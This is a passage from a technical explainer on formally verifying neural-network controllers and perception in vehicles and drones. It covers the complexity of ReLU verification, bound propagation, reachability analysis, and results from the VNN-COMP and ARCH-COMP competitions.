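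*Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for a whole range of camera positions at once and computes the lowest and highest possible value for every pixel. The blending step is difficult because different blobs may be in front at different positions. If the calculation lets several blobs be frontmost independently of one another, it can add all their colours together and turn the upper bound white. The paper avoids this by comparing blobs in pairs, which gives the same picture for a fixed camera but much tighter bounds for a range of positions.

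The scenes contain up to a million blobs. In one experiment, a camera circled an aeroplane at a distance of 40 m, and the researchers divided the circle into 62,832 intervals, each about 4 mm long. They proved that an image classifier recognises the aeroplane throughout 74.5% of the intervals. From sampled images, they estimated that it was right in 96.0%. For a truck, the figures were 31.9% and 71.8%. The computation for the aeroplane took 19 hours.

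The bounds also loosen quickly as the camera moves. In an earlier paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) let the camera shift by up to half a metre in an airport scene of 878,217 blobs, drawn at 160 by 160 pixels. The average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.64, on a scale where 1.73 means that a pixel could be any colour, while sampled images varied by only 0.07.

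These proofs all cover single images rather than a closed loop. Ji and colleagues leave visual control to future work, and the closed-loop proofs described above rely on much simpler image models. Ji and colleagues' method also assumes that the reconstruction matches reality. A reconstructed street contains only what was there when someone photographed it. To include a pedestrian who arrives later, an engineer must add one to the model and again decide what pedestrians can look like.

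### Bounding the error instead

A perception contract, like the one for emergency braking in *ScenicProver*, avoids describing images altogether and only requires the estimated distance to be within e metres of the true one under stated conditions. The braking proof needs only a small change to use this. If D is the estimate, the car carries on only if

D − e > vt + v²/(2b).

The true distance is at least D − e, so the old proof still applies. With e = 2 m, the car in the example starts to brake when the estimate falls to 37 m instead of 35 m.

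It is hard to show that the network satisfies the contract. The contracts for learned components in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) record the assumptions and intended outputs, but do not guarantee those outputs. A bound of 2 m, like the bounded position errors in the ground-robot proofs, does not help if the network misses the pedestrian completely. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. This is sensible, but a network that mistakes a pedestrian for part of a wall may detect nothing unusual.

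Engineers have no formula for the images, but they can estimate e from data using conformal prediction, which works for any network and any distribution of errors. Suppose they collect 999 images with known distances, calculate the network's error on each, and set e to the tenth-largest error. If a new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000. It exceeds e only if it is among the ten largest, so the probability that it exceeds e is at most 1%.

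But 1% per image is a weak guarantee for a car. A camera that takes 20 images a second takes 60 in the three seconds the car needs to stop, and the chance that at least one error exceeds e could be as high as 60%. To reduce that chance to 1% by this reasoning, engineers need a probability of 1 in 6,000 per image and at least 5,999 calibration images. The 1% is also an average. If a tenth of the images come from night driving, the bound could fail for 9.1% of the night images and 0.1% of the rest. Zheng and colleagues point to newer conformal bounds that vary with the state of the system, which can help where engineers know which differences matter.

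Some researchers apply the statistics to larger parts of the problem. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a model that produces one image per state, then uses conformal prediction to bound how far the real system's path can stray from the model's. Each calibration example can be a whole run, which addresses the problem of adding up failures over 60 images. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, by Ma, Wu and colleagues, combines an image generator and reachability analysis with statistical bounds that hold for any underlying distribution.

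All such bounds require the new data to resemble the old. In a closed loop, the car's own errors can make the new data different, because recordings of good driving contain few images of what follows a mistake, such as a pedestrian 3 m from the bumper of a car still travelling at 10 m/s.

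## What it costs to check a neural network

For each of the 16,384 cells in the runway proof, a verifier had to find the smallest and largest steering angles the network could produce. Engineers know the network exactly, so this step is purely mathematical and limited by the amount of computation it requires.

In general, the verifier receives a network N, a region R of inputs and a condition C on the outputs. It must either prove that

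N(x) satisfies C for every x in R

or find a counterexample, an x in R for which N(x) violates C. For a robustness proof, R is a photograph with all its permitted small changes, and C is that the label stays the same. For a network that controls brakes, R might be every speed up to 30 m/s with a pedestrian less than 10 m ahead, and C that the network commands full braking.

### Units that can be on or off

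Most of the networks that verifiers handle are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and a constant to get a number z, and outputs

max(0, z).

If z is positive, the unit is on and passes z along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

If every unit stayed on, or stayed off, throughout the region R, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula there. Linear programming can quickly check a linear formula over a region with flat sides, even with thousands of variables. Undecided units, whose z is positive for some inputs in R and negative for others, make checking harder. For each one, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Two undecided units give up to four cases, and 300 give up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

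The figure of 300 comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks each have six layers of 50 units. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and selects either "clear of conflict" or one of four kinds of turn.

Most of the 2^300 combinations can't occur. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off across a flat boundary in the five-dimensional space of inputs, and 50 such boundaries cut that space into at most 2.4 million pieces. Each later layer can cut every existing piece into at most 2.4 million smaller pieces, so six layers produce at most about 2 × 10^38 pieces. That is far fewer than 2^300 but still far too many to check one at a time.

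### A logic puzzle written as a network

Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no clever method is likely to avoid this growth for every network. (This is a different Katz from the runway study.) They showed that ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that computer scientists have studied for half a century. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. A small example is

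(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or not c).

A simplified version of the encoding takes a, b and c as inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. One ReLU per clause computes a penalty:

- max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 if all three variables are false, and 0 if at least one is true.
- max(0, a + b + c − 2) is 1 if all three are true, and 0 if at least one is false.

The inputs could also be fractions, which have no meaning in the puzzle, so the network adds a penalty of ½ − |a − ½| for a, and likewise for b and c. The penalty is zero only when the input is 0 or 1. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |a − ½| = max(0, a − ½) + max(0, ½ − a).

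Let P be the sum of all the penalties. It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the inputs form a solution to the formula. Setting a to 1 and the others to 0 gives P = 0. Setting all three to ½ satisfies both clause units but gives P = 1.5. So the property "P is above zero for every input" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m units, which is eight here.

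A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. A claimed counterexample is also quick to check, so finding one is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every verifier that always gives the right answer must take more than polynomial time on some networks.

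Those networks may be nothing like the ones engineers train, which don't encode logic puzzles. 3-SAT itself has the same gap between theory and practice. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that programs often solve practical formulas very efficiently, although some of these formulas still take exponential time.

### What the faster 3-SAT algorithm changes

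NP-completeness doesn't determine how much time the hard cases need. To estimate that time, researchers used to rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. They conjectured that, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. Since the encoding needs only 2n + m units, and m can be assumed proportional to n under this hypothesis, the worst-case time to check a ReLU network would also grow exponentially with the number of units.

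The hypothesis is false. OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it in October 2026, Anthropic in a paper called *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The new algorithms take about

2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where K is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. But the running time is still far from polynomial, which leaves P versus NP open. It also leaves the encoding intact, so checking ReLU networks is still NP-complete. What has gone is the argument that the worst-case cost must be fully exponential.

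An older conjecture gives nearly the same lower bound. Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that it is equivalent to saying that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. They also show that the bound carries over to other problems through encodings like the one above. If the hypothesis is true, no verifier can settle every network of N units in, say, 2^(N^0.99) steps. For N = 300, N^0.99 is about 283. The bound describes growth rather than any particular size, but the comparison suggests that the refutation changed little.

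The algorithm has not helped verifiers in practice, because it is useless at any size a computer could store. The factor log log n / √(log n) shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still 10/32 when n is 2^1024. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version would overtake the best existing methods for general 3-SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proves that a broad class of similar algorithms cannot overtake those methods below about 2^6000 variables, so tuning the constants won't make them practical.

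It is also unclear whether a usable 3-SAT algorithm would speed up network verification. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the speed-up carries over to another problem when that problem can be rewritten as 3-SAT without growing much. For some graph problems, the natural rewriting turns n unknowns into about n log n, and the advantage disappears. The growth looks worse for ReLU networks, because a formula of true and false variables has to represent the network's arithmetic bit by bit. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. With 32 variables for each weight's multiplication and addition, the formula would have over 400,000 variables, compared with the 300 units that a verifier splits on. A better rewriting might exist, since *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one for a graph problem to which the speed-up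 did not directly apply.

### Bounds first, cases second

Practical verifiers try to avoid most of the splitting by computing limits on what each unit can output, a technique called bound propagation. Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two ReLUs and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose y is a brake command that must never exceed 2.1. It never exceeds 2, since it climbs from 0 at x = −1 to 2 at x = 1 and then stays there. A verifier has to prove this without plotting the curve, because plotting is impossible with thousands of inputs.

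The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each number. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ lies between 0 and 3. h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So y is at most 3 − 0 = 3, which doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 3 only at x = 2, where h₂ is 1 rather than 0. Tracking each range separately ignores the fact that both units receive the same x.

Linear bounds keep this connection. The graph of h₁ lies on or below the straight line between its endpoints, so h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 2). The graph of h₂ lies on or above the line α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together these give

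y ≤ 0.75(x + 2) − α(x − 1).

The right-hand side can still reach 3 when α is 0 or 1, but when α is 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound is 2.25. The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose α refers to these slopes, searches for good values by improving them in many small steps.

Since 2.25 is still too high, the verifier now has to split a unit. Splitting on h₁ gives two cases:

1. If x ≤ −1, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, y ≤ 0.
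2. If x ≥ −1, then h₁ is exactly x + 1. With α at 1, the bound is (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2.

Both bounds are below 2.1, so the property holds. The verifier needed two cases instead of four because it never had to split h₂. Computing bounds and splitting only where they are too loose is called branch and bound. If the verifier can't prove a case, it splits that case again, and if the property is false, it should eventually find a counterexample. Many tools look for one by trying sample inputs before starting the proof.

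| Method | Proven upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges | 3 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | 2.25 |
| Linear bounds after one split | 2 |

The size of the region matters as much as the size of the network. If x could vary only between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit would always be on and the second always off. Then y would equal x + 1, and the check would need no splitting. A network with millions of units can be easy to check over a region so small that almost none of them are undecided.

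Verifiers have several ways to reduce the number of cases further. NeuralSAT uses one from 3-SAT solvers. When a combination of on and off settings is impossible, it identifies the settings that caused the conflict and rules out every other case that contains them. When there are only a few inputs, splitting the input region can take less computation than splitting the units. Reluplex, an earlier tool, extended the simplex method for linear programs. It let its candidate solution temporarily break the ReLU rule at some units, repaired those units one at a time, and split a unit only when repeated repairs failed.

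### The verification competition

In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days to check a single property of an ACAS Xu network. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The same networks are now a standard test in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, where tools have about two minutes for each property. These properties are unusually close to what engineers want to know, because the networks' inputs are distances, angles and speeds instead of pixels.

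Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition, in which seven tools were ranked on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 5 |
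| ViT | Labels small images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Draws a vehicle ahead and estimates its distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Metaroom | Labels images from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
| VGGNet16 | Labels photographs | 138 million | 150,528 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to check. In the cGAN benchmark, which resembles the braking car's problem, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. The largest version has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Each property restricts all five to small ranges.

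VGGNet16 has the most parameters in the competition and about 13.6 million ReLUs, so a proof is possible only if the allowed inputs already fix nearly all the ReLUs as active or inactive. Some of the properties to be verified let only one pixel change. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a three-by-three patch of pixels, so one pixel affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million units, though the effect spreads in later layers. Other properties let all 150,528 input values change. Fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include VGGNet16 in the main competition, so the organisers put it in a separate track.

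The modern image networks in the competition are much smaller. Vision transformers apply the architecture behind today's language models to images, and the ViT benchmark uses versions with only two or three layers. It also leaves out most properties that a simple method could prove and those for which an attack quickly found a counterexample. We can therefore use a tool's success rate on such a benchmark to compare it with other tools, but not to estimate the share of a real network's properties that it could prove.

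Time limits are also short, with at most six hours for all the properties in a benchmark together, on a rented machine that has at most one graphics processor in the common configurations. A car maker could afford much more computing power, but in the worst case each extra undecided unit doubles the work, so a thousand times the computing power handles only about ten more units. Better algorithms have helped more than that. Still, the α,β-CROWN team reports that a new technique more than halved the running time on some stability proofs, and in the worst case a gain of that size handles only one or two more units.

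### A hundredth of a millimetre

Metaroom shows how narrow a provable property can be. Its networks receive images from a camera that moves slightly, which resembles driving much more than changing each pixel independently does. But the properties cover camera shifts of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

If the braking car is moving at 20 m/s and its camera takes 20 images a second, the car travels a metre between images. Checking the network over that metre would take on the order of 100,000 such proofs, even if the pedestrian stood still, the light stayed the same and the car kept its direction. At one second per proof, that is more than a day of computing for a twentieth of a second of driving. Checking the 35 m that the car needs to stop would take more than a month. If the camera could also shift sideways by up to a metre, the number of proofs would be 100,000 times larger.

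The basic trade-off in checking image networks is that larger input regions require fewer proofs, but each proof involves more undecided units and looser bounds. The runway study avoided this trade-off by using an image generator with only four inputs.

### Rounding errors

Most of the mathematics behind these verifiers assumes exact numbers, but computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result that rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and different processors add up a unit's weighted inputs in different orders.

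Rounding threatens soundness in two ways. First, a verifier that computes its bounds with rounded arithmetic can get an upper limit slightly below the true one, and so certify an unsafe network as safe. Rounding every upper limit up and every lower limit down prevents this, but makes the bounds a little looser and usually slower to compute. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for rounding. Second, even an error-free proof about exact arithmetic may not apply to the network that runs in the car, where rounding makes each unit's output slightly off.

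In the two-unit network, a requirement that y never exceed 2 would hold in exact arithmetic, but the smallest upward rounding error could break it. If the limit were 2.1, the margin of 0.1 would be hundreds of thousands of times larger than the rounding errors in such a small calculation. In a deep network, rounding errors can build up from layer to layer, and a verifier may have proved the property with almost no margin.

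The competition has run into this problem with counterexamples, which ought to be the easiest results to check. For each one, tools had to submit an input and the network's output for it. Kaulen and colleagues found that some outputs were missing or differed from those of onnxruntime, the program the organisers used to run the networks, so they discarded all the submitted outputs and recomputed them. Even then, some counterexamples held on one machine but not on another.

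Wrong proofs are harder to catch. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer, as many as it gains from 15 correct ones, but the organisers usually don't know the correct answer in advance. If one tool reports that a property holds and another disagrees, the second must produce a valid counterexample. If nobody finds one, a wrong proof scores the same as a correct one. At least one entrant, seventh-placed SobolBox, doesn't claim to be sound. It samples inputs and reports a property as proved when its estimated bounds satisfy that property. NNV, which came fifth, can use conformal prediction on larger networks, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

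## What it costs to follow the whole loop over time

A neural network verifier checks a property of one pass through a network, but a proof about the braking car has to cover the closed loop over many passes, including the car's motion between decisions, from every possible starting state.

### A thermostat

Engineers call a system hybrid if it mixes continuous change with sudden switches. A thermostat is about the simplest example. Suppose a room cools by 1 to 2 °C an hour with the heater off and warms by 3 to 5 °C an hour with it on. The thermostat checks the temperature every six minutes and turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C.

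The room never gets colder than 18 °C. If a check finds it just above 19 °C, the heater stays off for another six minutes, in which the room loses at most 0.2 °C. So as long as the thermostat runs, the temperature never falls below 18.8 °C, and by the same reasoning it never rises above 21.5 °C.

The reachability problem is to determine whether a system can ever enter a given set of states. For safety, these are the unsafe states. The usual model is a hybrid automaton, which specifies the system's modes, how each variable changes in each mode, and when the system may switch modes. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) shows for which of these models the problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer.

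| Model | Reachability |
|---|---|
| Clocks that all run at the same speed and can be reset | Decidable |
| Variables that each change at a rate within a fixed range, never affect one another, and are reset whenever their range changes | Decidable |
| Clocks plus one stopwatch, which can pause and resume | Undecidable |
| Clocks plus one clock that runs at a different speed, if the model can compare their readings | Undecidable |

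For the second class, the algorithm replaces each variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values, then converts the result into a model with ordinary clocks. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though its running time can still be exponential.

Few physical systems meet these conditions. The thermostat violates the reset condition because switching on the heater abruptly changes how fast the temperature changes, but doesn't reset the temperature itself. The braking car violates the independence condition because the distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed. A system outside the decidable classes can still be easy to verify, as the thermostat was, but no single algorithm can handle all such systems.

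### A computer's memory in a clock

The undecidability proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple programs with two counters that hold whole numbers. Such a program can only add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether a counter is zero. Given enough time, these programs can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every one of them whether it eventually stops. Henzinger and colleagues show how to turn any such program into a hybrid automaton that reaches a certain mode if and only if the program stops. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

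In one version of the construction, a clock reading of 2^(1−n) stands for the counter value n, so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, ½ and ¼. Subtracting one from the counter means doubling the reading. To double a reading c, the automaton uses a variable that can run at two speeds:

1. The variable runs at speed 2 for c seconds, so it reaches 2c.
2. It then runs at speed 1, and the automaton times the clock's next reset so that the clock ends up at 2c.

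Using the speeds in the opposite order halves the reading, which adds one to the counter.

All the readings stay below a fixed limit, so restricting a system to a bounded range doesn't make the problem decidable. But the construction needs unlimited precision. A counter value of 50 corresponds to a reading of about 2 × 10^−15 seconds, which would be lost in the noise of any real thermostat. The theorem therefore applies to models rather than physical devices, but verifiers work on models too, and the usual equations of motion treat positions and speeds as exact real numbers.

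A neural network in the loop makes the reachability problem undecidable even if the physical side is trivial. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows this with a plant that only feeds the network's three outputs back as its next inputs. These three numbers represent the current line of a program and the values of its two counters. A network with six hidden layers carries out one program step on each pass, so the loop simulates the program. Checking one pass of a ReLU network is NP-complete, but with unlimited passes the problem is undecidable, even from a single starting state. This construction is less physical than the one with clocks because it stores the counters as whole numbers that can grow without limit.

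Schilling and Zimmermann also prove that, for a class of plants that includes simple models of adaptive cruise control, an algorithm that follows the loop one step further at a time will eventually find any failure. If there is no failure, it may search forever.

Tools avoid this by checking only a fixed period, such as five seconds. For piecewise linear plants, they could in principle compute the reachable set exactly over that period, but the network can cut the set into more pieces at every step. If each piece split into ten at every step, 50 steps would produce 10^50 pieces. Equations with sines and products, such as those of an aircraft, usually have no exact formula for the reachable set. Most tools therefore compute an over-approximation.

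### One turn of the loop

Suppose a network slows a car towards 8.5 m/s. Ten times a second, it reads the speed v and commands a deceleration of 2(v − 8.5). We write the network as a formula to make the arithmetic easy, but a verifier would have only its weights. The car starts between 30 and 30.5 m from a pedestrian, at 10 to 10.2 m/s.

1. The verifier encloses the possible states in a box, here 30 to 30.5 m by 10 to 10.2 m/s.
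2. It bounds the network's output over the box, as in the previous section. The deceleration is between 3 and 3.4 m/s².
3. It pushes the box through the equations of motion for 0.1 s. The lowest possible speed is now 10 − 0.34 = 9.66 m/s and the highest is 10.2 − 0.3 = 9.9 m/s. The distance is between 28.99 and 29.52 m.
4. It checks that the box contains no collision, and starts again from the new box.

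The third step must also cover every moment between the two decisions, since a collision could happen at any of them. A common method first finds a rough region that the motion cannot leave during a time step, then uses that region to bound the error of a more precise calculation.

In this example the calculated range of speeds has grown from 0.2 to 0.24 m/s, although the true range has shrunk to 0.16 m/s. A car at 10 m/s slows to 9.7 m/s, and a car at 10.2 m/s slows to 9.86 m/s. The calculation combined the fastest car with the weakest braking, but the network brakes the fastest car hardest.

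Each step multiplies the true width of the speed range by 0.8 and the computed width by 1.2. After five seconds, every car in the set is within 0.03 mm/s of 8.5 m/s, but the computed range is about 1,800 m/s wide. The method is still sound, but the range it computes is too wide to be useful.

The verifier can fix this by keeping track of how braking depends on speed. If it can bound the deceleration by 2(v − 8.5) plus or minus a small error, it can substitute that bound into the equation of motion. The new speed is then 0.8v + 1.7, plus or minus a small error, and the range of speeds shrinks as it should. CROWN-Reach, a tool built on the methods of the network verifier α,β-CROWN, takes this approach. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which represent a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval for the error.

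### A square that turns

Even an exact formula for each step doesn't help if the tool then has to put the result back in a box. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) explains this problem, called the wrapping effect, using a set of states that rotates. The states of a weight bouncing on a spring rotate this way if we plot its position against its velocity in suitable units.

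When a square with sides of 0.1 turns by 45 degrees, the smallest box with horizontal and vertical sides that contains it has sides 1.41 times as long. The next step turns the whole box, including corners the square never occupied, so the box grows again by the same factor. After eight steps, the real square has made a full turn and is back where it started, but the box has sides of 1.6, which is 16 times too long. After two full turns, the sides are 256 times too long.

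Smaller steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, the sides grow by a factor of about 480 in one full turn, because the tool puts the set in a new box 360 times instead of eight.

Tools can reduce the problem by tilting the box along with the motion. For a pure rotation, this removes nearly all the excess. But if the motion stretches the set much more in one direction than another, the sides of the tilted box become nearly parallel. Enclosing even small errors then adds long spikes at the corners. Neher and colleagues consider it normal for this method to break down. A later version makes the corners right angles again at every step, which is more reliable but adds some excess area.

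Boxes also fit badly when the set bends into a crescent, as it can with nonlinear equations. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes, which the tool CORA uses, can have curved edges, which reduces the error. Some error remains because a Taylor model's error interval is itself a box. In the simplest version of the method, that interval never gets narrower and often grows exponentially.

The main advantage of all these methods is following one set instead of dividing the whole state space into a grid. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) notes that the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables for many set-based methods, but exponentially for Hamilton-Jacobi methods, which usually work on a grid. A grid with 128 parts per variable, as in the runway proof, would need about 2 × 10^25 cells for a system with twelve variables.

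### Cutting the starting set into pieces

*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) describes splitting the set into smaller ones as another common remedy for wrapping. Cutting each side of the rotating square into ten gives 100 squares of side 0.01. After one turn in 45-degree steps, each has grown to a box of side 0.16. Together the boxes cover a square of side 0.25, compared with 1.6 without splitting. After a second turn they cover a square of side 2.65, so a proof over more turns needs much smaller starting squares.

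Splitting also leaves fewer of the network's units undecided. It can make an otherwise infeasible calculation routine when there are only two or three state variables.

A drone has twelve state variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Dividing each variable's range into ten slices makes 10^12 boxes. At one second per box, a single processor would need about 32,000 years to check them all. Even two slices per variable make 4,096 boxes. In practice, developers check many boxes in parallel and split only the variables that matter most, but they have to find out which variables those are.

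### Five seconds of flight

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, runs verification tools on the same hardware, all for closed-loop systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on twelve benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. The inputs are all plain numbers, such as positions and speeds.

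The benchmark closest to the braking car is adaptive cruise control. A car travelling at about 30 m/s follows another that starts 79 to 100 m ahead and suddenly slows down. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and decides ten times a second how hard to accelerate or brake. The tools had to prove that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, which totals 52 m at the starting speed. All four tools succeeded, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

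Other benchmarks were much harder. The times in this table are how long each tool took to find a proof:

| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Smaller starting set only |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
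| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | Smaller starting set only | Not proved | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Not proved | No result | Smaller starting set only |

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, starts level, within 0.4 m of a given point in each direction and moving at up to 0.4 m/s along each axis. The network has to bring it to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour and divided the starting set into 1,024 subsets. Halving those subsets once more in each of the six position and velocity variables would have produced 64 times as many, which would have taken about two and a half days at the same speed per subset.

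JuliaReach proved the property only for starting positions and speeds within 0.004 of the centre. That range is 100 times narrower than the original in each of six dimensions, so covering the original set would take 100^6, or 10^12, such boxes. JuliaReach needed roughly ten seconds for one box, so all of them would take over 300,000 years. CORA handled the whole set at once, so the choice of method matters a great deal.

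The pole on a cart has only four state variables, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run goes around the loop 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because the network acts so often. CORA succeeded after reducing each variable's starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

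No tool has solved the docking benchmark, although simulations suggest that the controller is safe. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus an allowance that grows with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule, the only one of its kind in the competition, for the failures. But CORA's computed set also grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

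A narrow margin may also be part of the trouble. At the closest starting point, 99 m away, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest permitted start is 0.396 m/s. An over-approximation that adds 7 mm/s at that point therefore contains a violation, even if the spacecraft never exceeds the limit. JuliaReach did find a proof after halving the range of starting speeds, although the rule was still nonlinear.

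Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points may make proofs easier. The obstacle-avoiding robot's second network was trained this way, which favoured behaviour that varies little across a set. CORA then needed 2.3 seconds instead of 412, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 subsets instead of 640. Developers who plan for verification can therefore avoid much of the work, at least for a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

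### What the verdicts depend on

Two of the benchmarks also show how much a proof can depend on details of the model. For a single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its requirement when the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and it found a violation with the same network and pendulum.

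The other benchmark is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response, but tools that can't follow all the choices may fix one in advance. A reader who saw only the word "verified" could easily miss this condition. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, but both found a violation for a pilot who always picks the worst one.

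The verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same twelve benchmarks with five tools and also reported results comparable to the previous year's. The main improvement in 2026 was speed. JuliaReach proved a double-pendulum property in 14 minutes instead of 40 after its developers rewrote some of its libraries.

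This is only weak evidence that the field has stalled. Several of the benchmarks are already easy, so better tools can do little more than solve them faster. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks. But the few hard cases are still hard after another year of work, even though their networks are tiny by current standards.

### From a drone to a street

The quadrotor's network has roughly 9,000 parameters. VGG16, the photograph classifier that also appears in VNN-COMP, has about 15,000 times as many. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes a tool that could already analyse VGG16, but only outside a control loop. A car that relies on cameras needs a network that can recognise what is in an image, though not necessarily one this large, and the car also has to decide how to drive.

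Modeling a street also takes more state variables than modeling a drone in empty air, because each pedestrian or vehicle adds at least four, two for position and two for velocity. Twenty pedestrians and vehicles add 80, and splitting the range of each of those variables just in half would make about 10^24 boxes.

Over-approximation also compounds over a long journey. A 20-minute journey with 20 decisions a second goes around the loop 24,000 times. If over-approximation widened the computed set by only 0.1% each time, an uncertainty of 1 cm at the start would become about 260,000 km by the end. The small braking proof worked for any length of time because it relied on an invariant. Safety certificates extend that idea to more complicated systems, so they also avoid following the loop step by step.

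## What can still be proved

Many of the difficulties described so far come from verifying a neural network together with everything around it. A proof can leave the network out if some simpler part of the car limits what the network can do. Fulton and colleagues call pessimism about formal methods for autonomous control premature, although they conclude that current techniques aren't sufficient for designing safe autonomous systems. Zheng and colleagues would verify the parts whose correctness engineers can state precisely, such as contracts and small guard programs, instead of trying to prove a large learned model correct. They would then use those parts to restrict what the model can do on the road.

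### A backup that can take over

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. Now the high-performance controller is often a neural network.

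Suppose a neural network drives the braking car and can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s², while the safe controller can only brake at full force. Every half second, the monitor lets the network carry on only if

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(At²/2 + vt).

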